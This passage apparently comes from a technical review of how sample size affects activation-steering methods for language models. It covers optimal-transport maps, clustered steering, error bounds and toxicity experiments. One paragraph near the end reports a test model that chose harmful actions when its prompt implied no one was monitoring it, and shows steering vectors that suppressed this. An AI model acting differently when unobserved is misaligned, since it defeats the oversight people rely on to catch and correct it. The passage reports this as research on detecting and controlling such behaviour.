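The random subspace had no effect, as expected. A random 32-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average less than 1% of any given vector's squared length, so it misses nearly all of the difference between the distributions. Matching the means in the residual subspace accounts for most of the improvement. Also matching the covariances lowered the share by another 2.8 points, but this gain is less certain because, with 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The full map also scored better on BLEU-1 and a general multimodal benchmark.

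The residual subspace generalises to new captions. Zhao and colleagues fitted it on 4,000 pairs, then used a linear classifier to separate faithful from hallucinated activations in the other 1,000. At layer 16, the classifier was 88.7% accurate in the residual subspace and 78.0% accurate in Nullu's subspace.

ResOT can still miss a difference that lies in a low-variance direction because it starts from the strongest hallucinated directions. In the two-coordinate example with r = 1, the topic coordinate is the strongest direction for both kinds of text, so step 2 removes it and leaves nothing to edit.

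On LLaVA-1.5, all three main measures got worse when the subspace dimension k rose above 32. Estimation error is an unlikely explanation with 5,000 pairs, since even at k = 128 it is little more than 1% of the variance in the idealised calculation. With a larger k, ResOT edits more directions that may have nothing to do with hallucination. It also excludes more of the faithful directions, because raising k raises r.

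Zhao and colleagues also tested ResOT with fewer pairs. With only 50, it still beat Nullu on hallucination, BLEU-1 and the multimodal benchmark, although results varied more between random draws than with larger sets. This is encouraging for teams with small samples, although part of the success probably comes from using paired captions. But Nullu deletes directions, so beating it does not show that the covariance part of the map is still useful with 50 pairs. CASTER requires at least two texts per direction before it fits a full matrix, and 50 texts per side is too few for that at k = 32. A shift within the residual subspace would need far fewer texts and might account for most of the benefit.

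## Smoothing the map with entropy or clusters

ResOT reduces estimation error by limiting the directions in which a map can act. Another option is to let the map act in every direction but make it smoother, so that each activation's destination depends on many sample texts. Entropic optimal transport does this by spreading each source text's pairing across many target texts, and clustered steering does it by pairing groups of texts.

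### Entropic optimal transport

A plan π is a joint distribution of a source activation X and a target activation Y, where X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. The entropic plan minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\|X-Y\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q).$$

P ⊗ Q is the plan that pairs activations at random. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from that random pairing. The regularisation strength ε sets the balance between the two terms. When ε is near 0, the plan is close to the ordinary optimal one, and when ε is large, it is close to random. Given samples, Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the plan quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of weights until both have the right totals.

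The entropic map sends each activation to its average destination under the plan, T_ε(x) = 𝔼[Y | X = x]. Rigollet and Stromme (2022), in *On the sample complexity of entropic optimal transport*, use a formula that also covers activations outside the sample:

$$\hat T_\varepsilon(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j(x)\,y_j,\qquad w_j(x)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{g_j-\|x-y_j\|^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The weights add up to 1. Sinkhorn's algorithm computes the corrections g_j so that every target text receives the same total weight.

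In the example with two texts per side, the source points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the targets are (1, 3) and (3, 3). With ε = 8, the plan sends 73% of the weight at (0, 0) to (1, 3) and 27% to (3, 3), so the map moves (0, 0) to their weighted average, (1.54, 3). With ε = 1 the destination is almost exactly (1, 3), and with ε = 80 it is (1.95, 3), close to the target mean. A new activation at (1, 1) goes to (1.76, 3) at ε = 8. As the activation moves, its destination changes gradually instead of jumping as it does under the nearest-neighbour map.

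### Dimension-free rates and their constants

*Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for distributions on a bounded region, the entropic cost (the minimum value of the expression above) can be estimated from n samples with an average error of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension. But the constant multiplying this rate contains the factor e^(κ/ε)/ε^⌊d/2⌋, where κ depends on the size of the region and on the cost function. *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (Mena and Weed, 2019) removed the exponential factor and extended the result to unbounded distributions with roughly Gaussian tails, but its bound has a higher power of 1/ε, about 5d/4.

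Steering needs the map as well as the cost. Rigollet and Stromme prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat T_\varepsilon(X)-T_\varepsilon(X)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{C_\varepsilon}{n}$$

in any dimension, so the squared error falls as fast as that of a sample mean. The constant C_ε does not contain d, provided we first rescale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1/2. However, it typically grows exponentially in 1/ε.

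The proof uses two functions, one for each distribution, that determine the entropic plan and together maximise a concave objective. Replacing the true distributions with samples tilts this objective by an amount of order n^(−1/2). The less curved the objective is near its maximum, the further this tilt can move the maximum. Chewi and colleagues conclude that this curvature is the key to the dimension-free rate. Rigollet and Stromme's lower bound on the curvature is e^(−5/ε)/ε, which is 0.007 at ε = 1 but only 2 × 10⁻²¹ at ε = 0.1.

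Mallery, Murphy and Aeron (2025), in *Synthesis and Analysis of Data as Probability Measures With Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport*, study how to recover the coefficients of an entropic average of several distributions. The estimation error is of order n^(−1/2) for bounded data, but their bound for unbounded, Gaussian-like distributions shrinks more slowly, at n^(−1/3). Neither exponent depends on d, and their simulations converged faster than the theory guarantees.

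*Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, June 2026) bounds the systematic error of the entropic cost by a term that grows as ε^(−α/2). The exponent α can be any number above the smaller of the two distributions' intrinsic dimensions, so only one of them needs to be low-dimensional. The random error has a variance of order 1/n, regardless of ε and d.

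| Work | Quantity estimated | Rate | Growth of the constant for small ε, at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevay and colleagues | Entropic cost | n^(−1/2) | e^(κ/ε) · ε^(−2048) |
| Mena and Weed | Entropic cost | n^(−1/2) | ε^(−5122) |
| González-Sanz and colleagues | Entropic cost | n^(−1/2) | about ε^(−2048), or about ε^(−10) if one intrinsic dimension is 20 |
| Rigollet and Stromme | Entropic map, squared error | n^(−1) | exponential in 1/ε |

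Entropy removes the dimension from the exponent of n, but the dimension still affects how fast the constant in the error bound grows as we reduce the smoothing, ε. If the constant grows as ε^(−2048), halving ε multiplies the error bound by 2²⁰⁴⁸. Compensating for that takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, times as many texts. The plug-in estimate of W1 needs the same factor to halve its error.

Genevay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations with uniform distributions on a cube. For ε of 1 or more, the error fell at about the same rate in every dimension they tried. For smaller ε, the rate varied a lot with the dimension.

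### The price of strong smoothing

These rates describe how quickly the fitted entropic map approaches the true entropic map, which can itself be far from the optimal transport map. In the running Gaussian example, with its shift v of length 10, the true entropic map is

$$T_\varepsilon(x)=v+c\,x,\qquad c=\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+16}-\varepsilon}{4}.$$

The optimal map has c = 1. A smaller c pulls every activation towards the target mean, and as ε grows, c falls to 0 and all activations end up at that mean.

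| ε | c | Squared error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 0.84 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 2,670 |

Leaving activations unchanged gives a squared error of 100, so even with unlimited data the entropic map helps only if ε is below about 0.68. That is tiny compared with the squared distance between typical points, which is over 8,000. Rigollet and Stromme's theorem assumes data in a ball of radius 1/2, and these activations lie about 64 from their mean, so rescaling them to fit turns 0.68 into about 0.00004. Their proof's bound on the systematic error of the entropic cost has the constant εe^(15/ε), which has more than 150,000 digits at this ε, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

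With 32 texts per side, no value of ε works in this example. The fitted map always returns a weighted average of the 32 target activations, so it loses nearly all of the activation's own variation. Its squared error averages at least 4,190 whatever the weights, compared with 256 for the fitted shift. A small ε raises the error close to the nearest-neighbour map's 8,190, because one target text then receives almost all the weight.

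We could instead reduce ε as the sample grows, to recover the ordinary transport cost. Genevay and colleagues show that the entropic cost exceeds the ordinary one by at most about 2εd·log(1/ε) when ε is small, so guaranteeing the same gap in higher dimensions requires a smaller ε. González-Sanz and colleagues choose ε to balance this gap against the sampling error, and get a total error of order n^(−1/(α+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. With α = 20, halving the error takes about 4 million times as many texts.

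They also analyse a quadratic penalty in place of the KL term. It gives many source-target pairs a weight of exactly zero, so each source activation is spread over fewer targets. For squared distances, the resulting estimate of the ordinary transport cost converges at the rate n^(−2/(d+4)). This is close to the best possible rate of n^(−2/d), which is itself impractically slow.

### Pairing clusters of activations

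A map can avoid losing an activation's own variation by averaging displacements instead of destinations, and adding the result to the activation. CHaRS, the clustered method of Abdullaev and colleagues, does this. They start by modelling the source and target distributions as mixtures of Gaussians. A full map would then combine a separate affine map for every pair of components, but the covariance matrices are large and noisy in high dimensions. CHaRS therefore drops the covariances and keeps one displacement per source cluster:

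1. Divide each sample into k clusters with k-means, which puts every activation in the cluster with the nearest centre. Let μᵢ and νⱼ be the centres of the source and target clusters, and pᵢ and qⱼ the shares of the sample in each.
2. Find the entropic plan between the two sets of clusters. Its entry πᵢⱼ is the share of the sample that source cluster i sends to target cluster j, so row i adds up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ.
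3. Compute the displacement from each source centre to its average destination:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\nu_j-\mu_i .$$

4. During generation, replace each activation x with x + α·Σᵢ wᵢ(x)Dᵢ, where α is the strength. The routing weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1 and are larger for clusters near x:

$$w_i(x)\propto p_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-\mu_i\|^2}{\sigma h(x)}\right).$$

Here h(x) is the median squared distance from x to the source centres, and the bandwidth σ controls how much more heavily nearby clusters are weighted than distant ones.

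With one cluster, CHaRS adds the difference-of-means vector to every activation. Each text becomes its own cluster when there are 32 texts and 32 clusters. In between, with n texts and k clusters, each centre is the mean of only about n/k texts. If the clusters were as spread out as the whole sample, the squared error of each centre would be k times that of the overall mean, though tighter clusters reduce this error. Wide routing averages out much of the error, but it also makes the added vector similar for all activations.

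### The displacements average to the difference of means

The October 2026 study *One Vector or Many?* proves an identity that limits what the pairing can contribute. If we weight each displacement by its cluster's share of the sample, the average is the difference-of-means vector, whatever the plan:

$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,(\nu_j-\mu_i)=m_T-m_S .$$

The first step uses the definition of Dᵢ and the fact that row i of the plan sums to pᵢ. In the double sum, each target centre νⱼ has total weight qⱼ, because column j sums to qⱼ, and each source centre μᵢ has total weight pᵢ. The average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole sample, which is m_T for the target and m_S for the source.

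For example, suppose three quarters of the source texts cluster around (0, 0) and the rest around (4, 0). The target has two equal clusters, centred at (1, 3) and (3, 3), so the difference of means is (1, 3). The optimal pairing gives displacements of (5/3, 3) for the large source cluster and (−1, 3) for the small one. A completely random pairing sends both source clusters to the target mean, with displacements of (2, 3) and (−2, 3). The size-weighted average displacement is (1, 3) in both cases.

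The push on an activation therefore differs from the difference-of-means vector by Σᵢ(wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ, so a clustered map differs from the difference-of-means shift only for activations whose routing weights differ from the cluster sizes. How much the weights can differ from the sizes depends mainly on the bandwidth σ. For two clusters of equal size that are both no farther from x than the median distance, the weight on one can be at most 2.7 times the weight on the other at σ = 1, and at most about 22,000 times at σ = 0.1.

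### Clustered maps against a constant shift

The study fitted clustered maps to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments and tested them on Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. By default, the CHaRS code uses text averages, four clusters and σ = 1. With these settings, the four cluster centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is almost equally far from all of them. The token's routing weights stay near the cluster sizes, and the average push was within 3% of the difference of means.

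The generated text hardly differed either. The main test compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference-of-means vector, with both applied at every layer. The study counted two methods as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference was within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. CHaRS and Mean-AcT met this standard in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and both measures. CHaRS had earlier produced fewer toxic continuations than Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B (0.53% against 0.67%), but that advantage did not appear in these runs. The tests used only one fit of each method, so they don't measure variation between fits.

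The identity then led to a "selective" map, whose routing weights depart much further from the cluster sizes. This map uses about 30,000 individual tokens per side, 32 clusters, a bandwidth of 0.1 and weak regularisation, and edits a single layer. The table compares several clustered maps with the difference-of-means vector at strength 3 on 3,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each figure is the change in the average score from a toxicity classifier.

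| Map | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | +1% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −18% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −61% |
| Nearly constant, 32 clusters | −30% | −29% |

Across three random starts of k-means, the 32-cluster selective map left 37–39% less toxicity than the constant shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. The shift had already removed 76–85% of the toxicity, so the remaining amounts are small. On Gemma, the classifier scored 50 of the 3,000 continuations at 0.5 or more with the shift and 26 with the selective map. On Granite, the count fell from 128 to 30.

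At the same strength, the selective map made the text somewhat less fluent than the shift did. But the shift needs a higher strength to remove as much toxicity. When both removed the same amount, the selective map's text was more fluent, with a median perplexity 7.2% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

The evidence is stronger for Granite, where two other classifiers confirmed the advantage, than for Gemma, where only one of them did. The settings came partly from pilot runs on the same prompts, which may have exaggerated the gains on both models.

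Part of the selective map's gain could come from a better overall direction rather than from treating tokens differently. The nearly constant map uses the same clusters and pairing as the selective map, but routes almost equally to all clusters and ignores their sizes, so every token gets nearly the same push. It still left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means. Its push is 4–10% longer in the difference-of-means direction and has a small sideways component.

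The selective map left less toxicity than the nearly constant one on Granite, but not significantly less on Gemma. The maps differ both in bandwidth and in whether they use cluster sizes, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two differences. Two useful tests, which the study did not run, would be to add the selective map's average push to every token and to pair the same clusters without optimal transport.

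### Sensitivity to fitting choices

The regularisation strength matters much more once the routing is narrow. Raising it 100-fold, to the default in the CHaRS code, made many of the selective map's continuations collapse into repeated fragments at strength 3. The share of four-word sequences in a continuation that were distinct was about 0.9 with the constant shift, but fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite with the strongly regularised map.

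This is probably because the клuster map is pulled towards the target mean, as the entropic map is. With strong regularisation, each source cluster spreads its weight over nearly all the target clusters, so every displacement ends near the same point. Narrow routing then moves each token by its own cluster's displacement, which removes much of the difference between clusters. The study measured a larger sideways push under strong regularisation, consistent with this explanation, but did not test whether it causes the damage.

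The random start of k-means can also matter. In maps that ignore cluster sizes, changing only the random seed moved the average push by 12–29% of its length at σ = 1 with strong regularisation. These maps give a tiny cluster as much weight as a large one, so their average push need not equal the difference of means. In the example above, the unweighted average displacement is (1/3, 3) with the optimal pairing and (0, 3) with the random one, instead of (1, 3).

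Using cluster sizes makes the average push much more stable, because it equals the difference of means, which does not depend on how we divide the sample. Changing the seed or refitting on 80% of the data then moved the average push by only about 3–6%. The selective map also uses cluster sizes, but its narrow routing makes it sensitive to the seed. On Granite at strength 3, the worst of the three seeds left about 25% more toxicity than the best.

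These figures come from 2,000 comments per side. The average pushes from two independent sets of that size would differ about 2.8 times as much as those from an 80% subsample and the full set. With 32 comments per side, this difference would be about eight times larger. Two teams that each collected 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments could therefore get average pushes that differ by roughly the length of the push itself, even if both used cluster sizes.

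## From estimation error to unreliable steering

Two teams that each fit a map to 32 texts per side can get quite different maps. The difference matters to users only if it changes the text the model writes. For that to happen, an error in the map must change the distribution of edited activations, and that change must persist through the remaining layers. Researchers have measured the effect at some of these steps but have only a mathematical bound for others.

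### From the map to the distribution

Let T be an exact transport map from the source P to the target Q, and let T̂ be the fitted map. Write P̂ for the steered distribution, which is the distribution of T̂(X) when X is a random source activation. Then

$$W_2(\hat P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\hat T(X)-T(X)\|^2}.$$

The right side is the root-mean-square (RMS) error of the map. The proof takes two lines:

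- T(X) has distribution Q, so pairing each T̂(X) with T(X) gives a plan for moving P̂ onto Q, and the average squared movement of this plan is the squared RMS error.
- W2² is the smallest average squared movement over all such plans, as Balakrishnan and colleagues define it, so it can't be larger.

The bound holds for every exact transport map T, so the fitted map matches the target well if it is close to any one of them. It can still be far from the optimal map, like the crossed map in the example with two texts per side.

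For a constant shift, the bound can be exact. In the running Gaussian example, the target is the source shifted by a vector of length 10, and a shift fitted to 32 texts per side misses that vector by about 16. The steered distribution is then the target displaced by about 16, so steering increases the W2 distance to the target from 10 to about 16.

But W2 counts every direction equally, and a behaviour may not depend on all of them. Suppose the toxicity of the text depends only on where an activation lies along the true vector. The sampling error in any single direction has a standard deviation of √(2/32) = 0.25, so the fitted shift moves activations by 10 ± 0.25 along that vector. Nearly all of the error lies in the other 4,095 directions, where it would not affect toxicity but could harm fluency or knowledge if later layers respond to those directions. This may be why maps fitted to 32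 sentences can reduce toxicity even though the theory predicts a large error.

We can also bound the effect on behaviour. If a toxicity score changes by at most L when an activation moves by one unit, the average scores of steered and target activations differ by at most L times the RMS error. However, L is set by the most sensitive direction, so this bound may be far too pessimistic for a deep network.

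### Rare large errors

A small average error doesn't rule out large errors on a few inputs. If the RMS error is 1, a map can be off by 10 or more on at most 1% of inputs, because each of those inputs has a squared error of at least 100 and the average squared error is 1. A map that is exact on 99% of inputs and off by 10 on the rest reaches this limit.

A 1% failure rate is high when a model applies the map at every token. If failures were independent, a 200-token reply would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

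How much the error varies across inputs depends on the map. If the true map is a shift, a fitted shift is off by the same vector on every input. With a scale and shift, the error grows away from the mean, because an error in the scale multiplies the distance from the mean. For a Gaussian coordinate z standard deviations from its mean, the expected squared error is about (2 + z²)/n. At z = 4 this is 18/n, six times the average of 3/n over all inputs. Apple's rule limits these errors by leaving values outside the observed range unedited.

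### Errors across layers

Most distribution-matching methods edit many layers, so each layer receives the errors of the edits before it. Let e_ℓ be the distance between the activation after ℓ edited layers and the activation that exact maps would have produced. Suppose each layer amplifies an incoming error by at most 5%, and its own map adds an error of at most 1. Then

$$e_\ell\;\le\;1.05\,e_{\ell-1}+1,\qquad e_{32}\;\le\;\frac{1.05^{32}-1}{0.05}\approx 75.$$

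The total error would be at most 32 without amplification, about 201 with 10% amplification per layer, and about 16 if each layer instead shrank incoming errors by 5%.

These totals assume that all the errors point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add instead, and the total at 5% amplification is about 15. The 5% is an illustration, and a real model may amplify some directions and damp others.

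Linear-AcT fits the layers in order, so each map is fitted to activations that earlier maps have already moved. This accounts for the earlier edits but not for their sampling error. The first map moves the mean of the 32 source texts exactly onto the target sample's mean, because it was fitted to those same texts. Its error appears only on new texts, so the second map can't correct it. Apple's researchers acknowledge that fitting maps to already-moved activations makes the estimation problem harder.

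Rodríguez and colleagues attribute poor performance on new inputs to layer-by-layer fitting, which is why they trained all of LinEAS's maps together. Their comparison of different layer types is a useful test of this explanation because Linear-AcT and LinEAS used the same form of map, the same layers and 32 sentences per side. The table shows the share of continuations of the TET prompts that a classifier flagged as toxic.

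| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT, normalisation layers | LinEAS, normalisation layers | Linear-AcT, attention outputs | LinEAS, attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.4% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 24.3% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 20.6% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 13.6% |

At the normalisation layers, Linear-AcT made two of the models more toxic, while joint training made all four less toxic. This is good evidence that interactions between layers can ruin an edit. At the attention outputs, joint training helped much less, and on Gemma it did slightly worse. Part of LinEAS's advantage may also come from stopping after 1,000 gradient steps, which limits how closely the maps can fit the 32 sentences.

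### Changing the sample size and measuring behaviour

Rodríguez and colleagues also repeated their toxicity experiment with 1,024 sentences per side and tested the edited models on the same sets of prompts, which were separate from the fitting data. Linear-AcT gives the clearest comparison between sample sizes because it computes its maps directly from the data. LinEAS also had ten times as many training steps with the larger sample, so its results combine the effects of sample size and training length.

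| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT, 32 sentences | Linear-AcT, 1,024 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 13.6% |

The figures are again the share of TET continuations flagged as toxic. More data helped on every model, but using 32 sentences gave 77–82% of the reduction from using 1,024. MMLU scores barely changed. In theory, the larger sample cuts the squared estimation error 32-fold, so most of that error apparently had little effect on toxicity. *Steering by Influence* also found only small gains on TruthfulQA from the same increase in data.

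The larger sample did make the results more consistent. Each unedited model had the same perplexity on Wikipedia text in every run, so any variation after the edit must come from differences between the fitted maps. With Linear-AcT, the standard deviation of perplexity across runs was 0.03 to 0.16 with 32 sentences and 0.01 to 0.04 with 1,024, a drop by a factor of three to five, depending on the model. If the runs used different sentences, sampling theory predicts a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

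Sampling error did far more damage in contrastive activation addition (CAA), another method the team tested. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector to the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer. The team applied it at either the middle layer or every layer. The table shows the MMLU scores, on which guessing would give 25%.

| Model | No edit | Middle layer, 32 sentences | Every layer, 32 sentences | Every layer, 1,024 sentences |
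|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.0 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 48.3 | 44.8 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 61.0 | 60.5 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 73.5 | 48.6 | 68.6 |

With 32 sentences, editing every layer destroyed much of what the models knew, or at least their ability to use it. On three of the four models, a larger sample restored most of the loss. This is strong evidence that sampling error can reach behaviour, and that repeating a noisy edit at every layer makes the damage much worse. (Editing only the middle layer did little harm, but it hardly reduced toxicity either.)

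DeepSeek-7B did not recover, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause there. CAA normally computes each layer's vector from the unedited model. If each layer passes most of its input to the next, adding the full difference at every layer moves activations many times too far, even if each vector is exact.

These experiments measured the number of texts and the resulting behaviour, but not the steps in between, such as the error of the map or how much each layer amplified it. For those steps, we have only bounds and idealised examples.

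### Inputs unlike the fitting sample

The theory so far assumes that new inputs come from the same source distribution as the texts used to fit the edit. But a deployed model mostly receives ordinary requests, and an edit designed for toxic activations will also change harmless ones.

Applying a shift to every activation can give a larger error than making no edit, even when the shift is estimated exactly. Suppose 5% of activations come from the source and 95% already come from the target, and the true shift has length 10. Making no edit gives an average squared error of 5, because only the source activations are in the wrong place. Applying the exact shift to everything gives 95, because it moves the target activations out of place. Fitting the shift on more texts would not reduce this error, since the shift is already exact. A classifier that decides when to apply the shift would have to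 be wrong less than 5% of the time to beat no edit. The calculation treats an unnecessary edit as just as bad as a missing one, which may not suit every application.

The classifiers of *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), which first appeared in December 2025, are meant to prevent such unnecessary edits, and they work with other steering methods as well as LinEAS. At each layer, the classifier learns to separate unwanted texts from "control" texts that the edit should leave alone. For an activation t, the classifier gives a probability h(t) that t is unwanted, and the model uses

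$$(1-h(t))\,t+h(t)\,T(t).$$

Steering therefore hardly moves an activation that looks harmless. The classifier uses text averages projected onto their top five principal directions, so it has few parameters to fit. AlphaSteer, another adaptive method, learns on the order of d² parameters, so it is more likely to overfit a small sample.

The experiments used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences. Each method used the strength that produced the least toxicity without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The table shows the share of TET continuations flagged as toxic.

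| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

DSAS also improved a third method, inference-time intervention (ITI), on all three models. Since the limits on side effects were the same for every method, the results suggest that much of the usual damage comes from editing activations that didn't need editing.

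A second test used source sentences about bananas and target sentences that refused to discuss the topic. Given the opening "Once upon a time", a model with ordinary CAA continued with a passage about programming, while a model with CAA and DSAS wrote about an old man and his children. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with CAA and DSAS no longer mentioned bananas but wrote an incoherent passage about numbered files, so the classifier can limit where an edit acts without making the edit work well.

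The DSAS experiments also compared single tokens with text averages. In Gemma-2-2B, the means of tokens that the classifier rated clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic were 2.84 times as far apart as the means of the text averages. This may explain why DSAS worked best at strengths above 1. However, choosing tokens by classifier score favors the most extreme ones, which exaggerates the gap.

### Inputs that respond in opposite ways

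Collecting more texts can't fix a map family that is too simple. A constant shift, for example, doesn't correct differences in spread, and it fails when the same movement helps some inputs and harms others.

Suppose a behaviour moves activations by a vector u in 70% of contexts and by −u in the other 30%. The average difference is 0.4u. Adding it strengthens the behaviour in most contexts and weakens it in the rest. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 0.4u. A map that treats the two kinds of context differently could help, as could a separate vector for each.

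*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports that Tan and colleagues had earlier found cases in which steering had the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of inputs.

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict such failures. For each of his 36 behaviours, he fitted a steering vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. He measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour on each question, and counted how often the preference moved the wrong way.

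The first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between the paired activation differences and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. In the six least steerable behaviours, many of the individual differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector.

Directional agreement is closely related to the noise ratio r, which determines how many texts it takes to estimate a difference-of-means vector. The cosine between one paired difference and the true vector is typically about 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.5 for r = 3 and 0.25 for r = 15. When agreement is low, a team therefore needs more pairs to estimate the vector, and the vector describes individual inputs less well.

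Braun used enough pairs to make the first effect small, so we can separate the two. With 250 pairs and r = 15, the fitted vector has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true difference of means, and even at r = 50 the cosine would be 0.91. Most of the unreliability in the least steerable behaviours he tested must therefore have another cause, and collecting more pairs would probably not help much.

The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two means and computed

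$$d'=\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}},$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the projected means for answers with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. For two Gaussians with equal spread, d′ = 1 means that 31% of activations lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. At d′ = 4, only 2% do. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer, and the pattern also held when Braun used directions from two standard linear classifiers instead of the difference of means.

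Braun concludes that a single linear direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. His results fit this explanation, but they are correlations across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, at one layer of one model. The results are still useful, since a team can compute both predictors from its fitting activations before steering.

### Directions that detect a behaviour but do not control it

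But high separability doesn't guarantee that a steering vector will have the right effect. Torop and colleagues found vectors that reliably point towards activations from text that contains a concept, yet adding them to the model's activations makes it express the concept less. They call these inverted steering vectors.

The August 2026 study covers five concepts, including truthfulness and wealth-seeking, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for a total of 15 combinations of model and concept. The vectors are differences of means at the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens.

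For each combination, Torop and colleagues first kept only heads whose vectors separated the two kinds of text well, in most cases with an AUC above 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random text without it. They steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths, both positive and negative, and measured the model's preference between two answers. They used the validation results to choose three strongly inverted and three strongly regular vectors per combination, or 45 of each, and tested these again on new questions.

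Many of the inverted vectors had strong and consistent effects on the new questions. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for the wealth-seeking answer fell steadily as the strength rose. Torop and colleagues chose the 45 vectors because they were inverted, so we can't estimate from this study how common such vectors are.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because a vector dominated by noise would not separate unseen texts this well. The output of one head also has far fewer coordinates than a full activation, so its mean is easier to estimate.

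A simple mechanism could produce the inversion. Suppose one coordinate rises whenever the text is toxic, and a later layer uses that coordinate to make toxic words less likely. The coordinate would be an excellent detector of toxicity, but raising it would make the text less toxic. Lowering it to match non-toxic text would remove that suppression and make toxic words more likely. Nobody has shown that the inverted vectors work this way, and Torop and colleagues did not try to identify the cause.

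Exactly matching the model's whole internal state would avoid the problem, because the later layers would receive the same distribution of inputs as they do for wanted text. The edits discussed so far match only a single head, one coordinate at a time, or an average over tokens, and the rest of the state may still carry the unwanted signal.

Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the inversion without generating any text. They steer one head and measure whether the outputs of later heads move towards the concept or away from it. The sign of the average response distinguished inverted vectors from regular ones with 82% accuracy. The number of prompts needed to estimate each response grows as the inverse square of the permitted error. The dimension doesn't appear directly in their bound, although it can affect the constants.

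They then used this test to improve ITI, which steers the heads that best separate the two kinds of text. When the test suggested a head was inverted, they reversed the sign of its vector. Each experiment tried to either increase or decrease a concept, and a language model rated the concept's strength in open-ended answers. The sign changes improved 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. All 20 experiments on Gemma and Olmo improved, compared with seven of ten on Qwen. This is strong evidence that ordinary ITI often pushes some heads the wrong way, and that fixing the sign can matter more than estimating the vector more precisely.

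### Optimising the behaviour directly

Instead of matching distributions, a team could optimise a steering vector for the behaviour it wants. It picks a prompt and a completion, then uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the completion more or less likely. Vectors optimised on a single prompt have sometimes generalised to many others. In one test, a model had learned to choose harmful actions when its prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Researchers optimised each vector on one prompt where the model behaved well. Subtracting the best vector made the model choose the harmless action on most of the prompts where it had misbehaved.

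One example can achieve this because its gradient shows how a small change in each of the thousands of coordinates would affect the chosen completion for that prompt. The activation from one text is a noisy draw from a distribution, and it doesn't show how later layers will respond to an edit. The gradient also measures control directly, so a vector that merely detects the behaviour has no advantage.

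A single pair of examples is rarely enough when the steering vector is just the difference between two activations. In Apple's toxicity tests, ActAdd, which uses one contrasting pair, lowered the share of outputs flagged as toxic only from 4.17% to 3.96% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 5.57% on Llama-3-8B.

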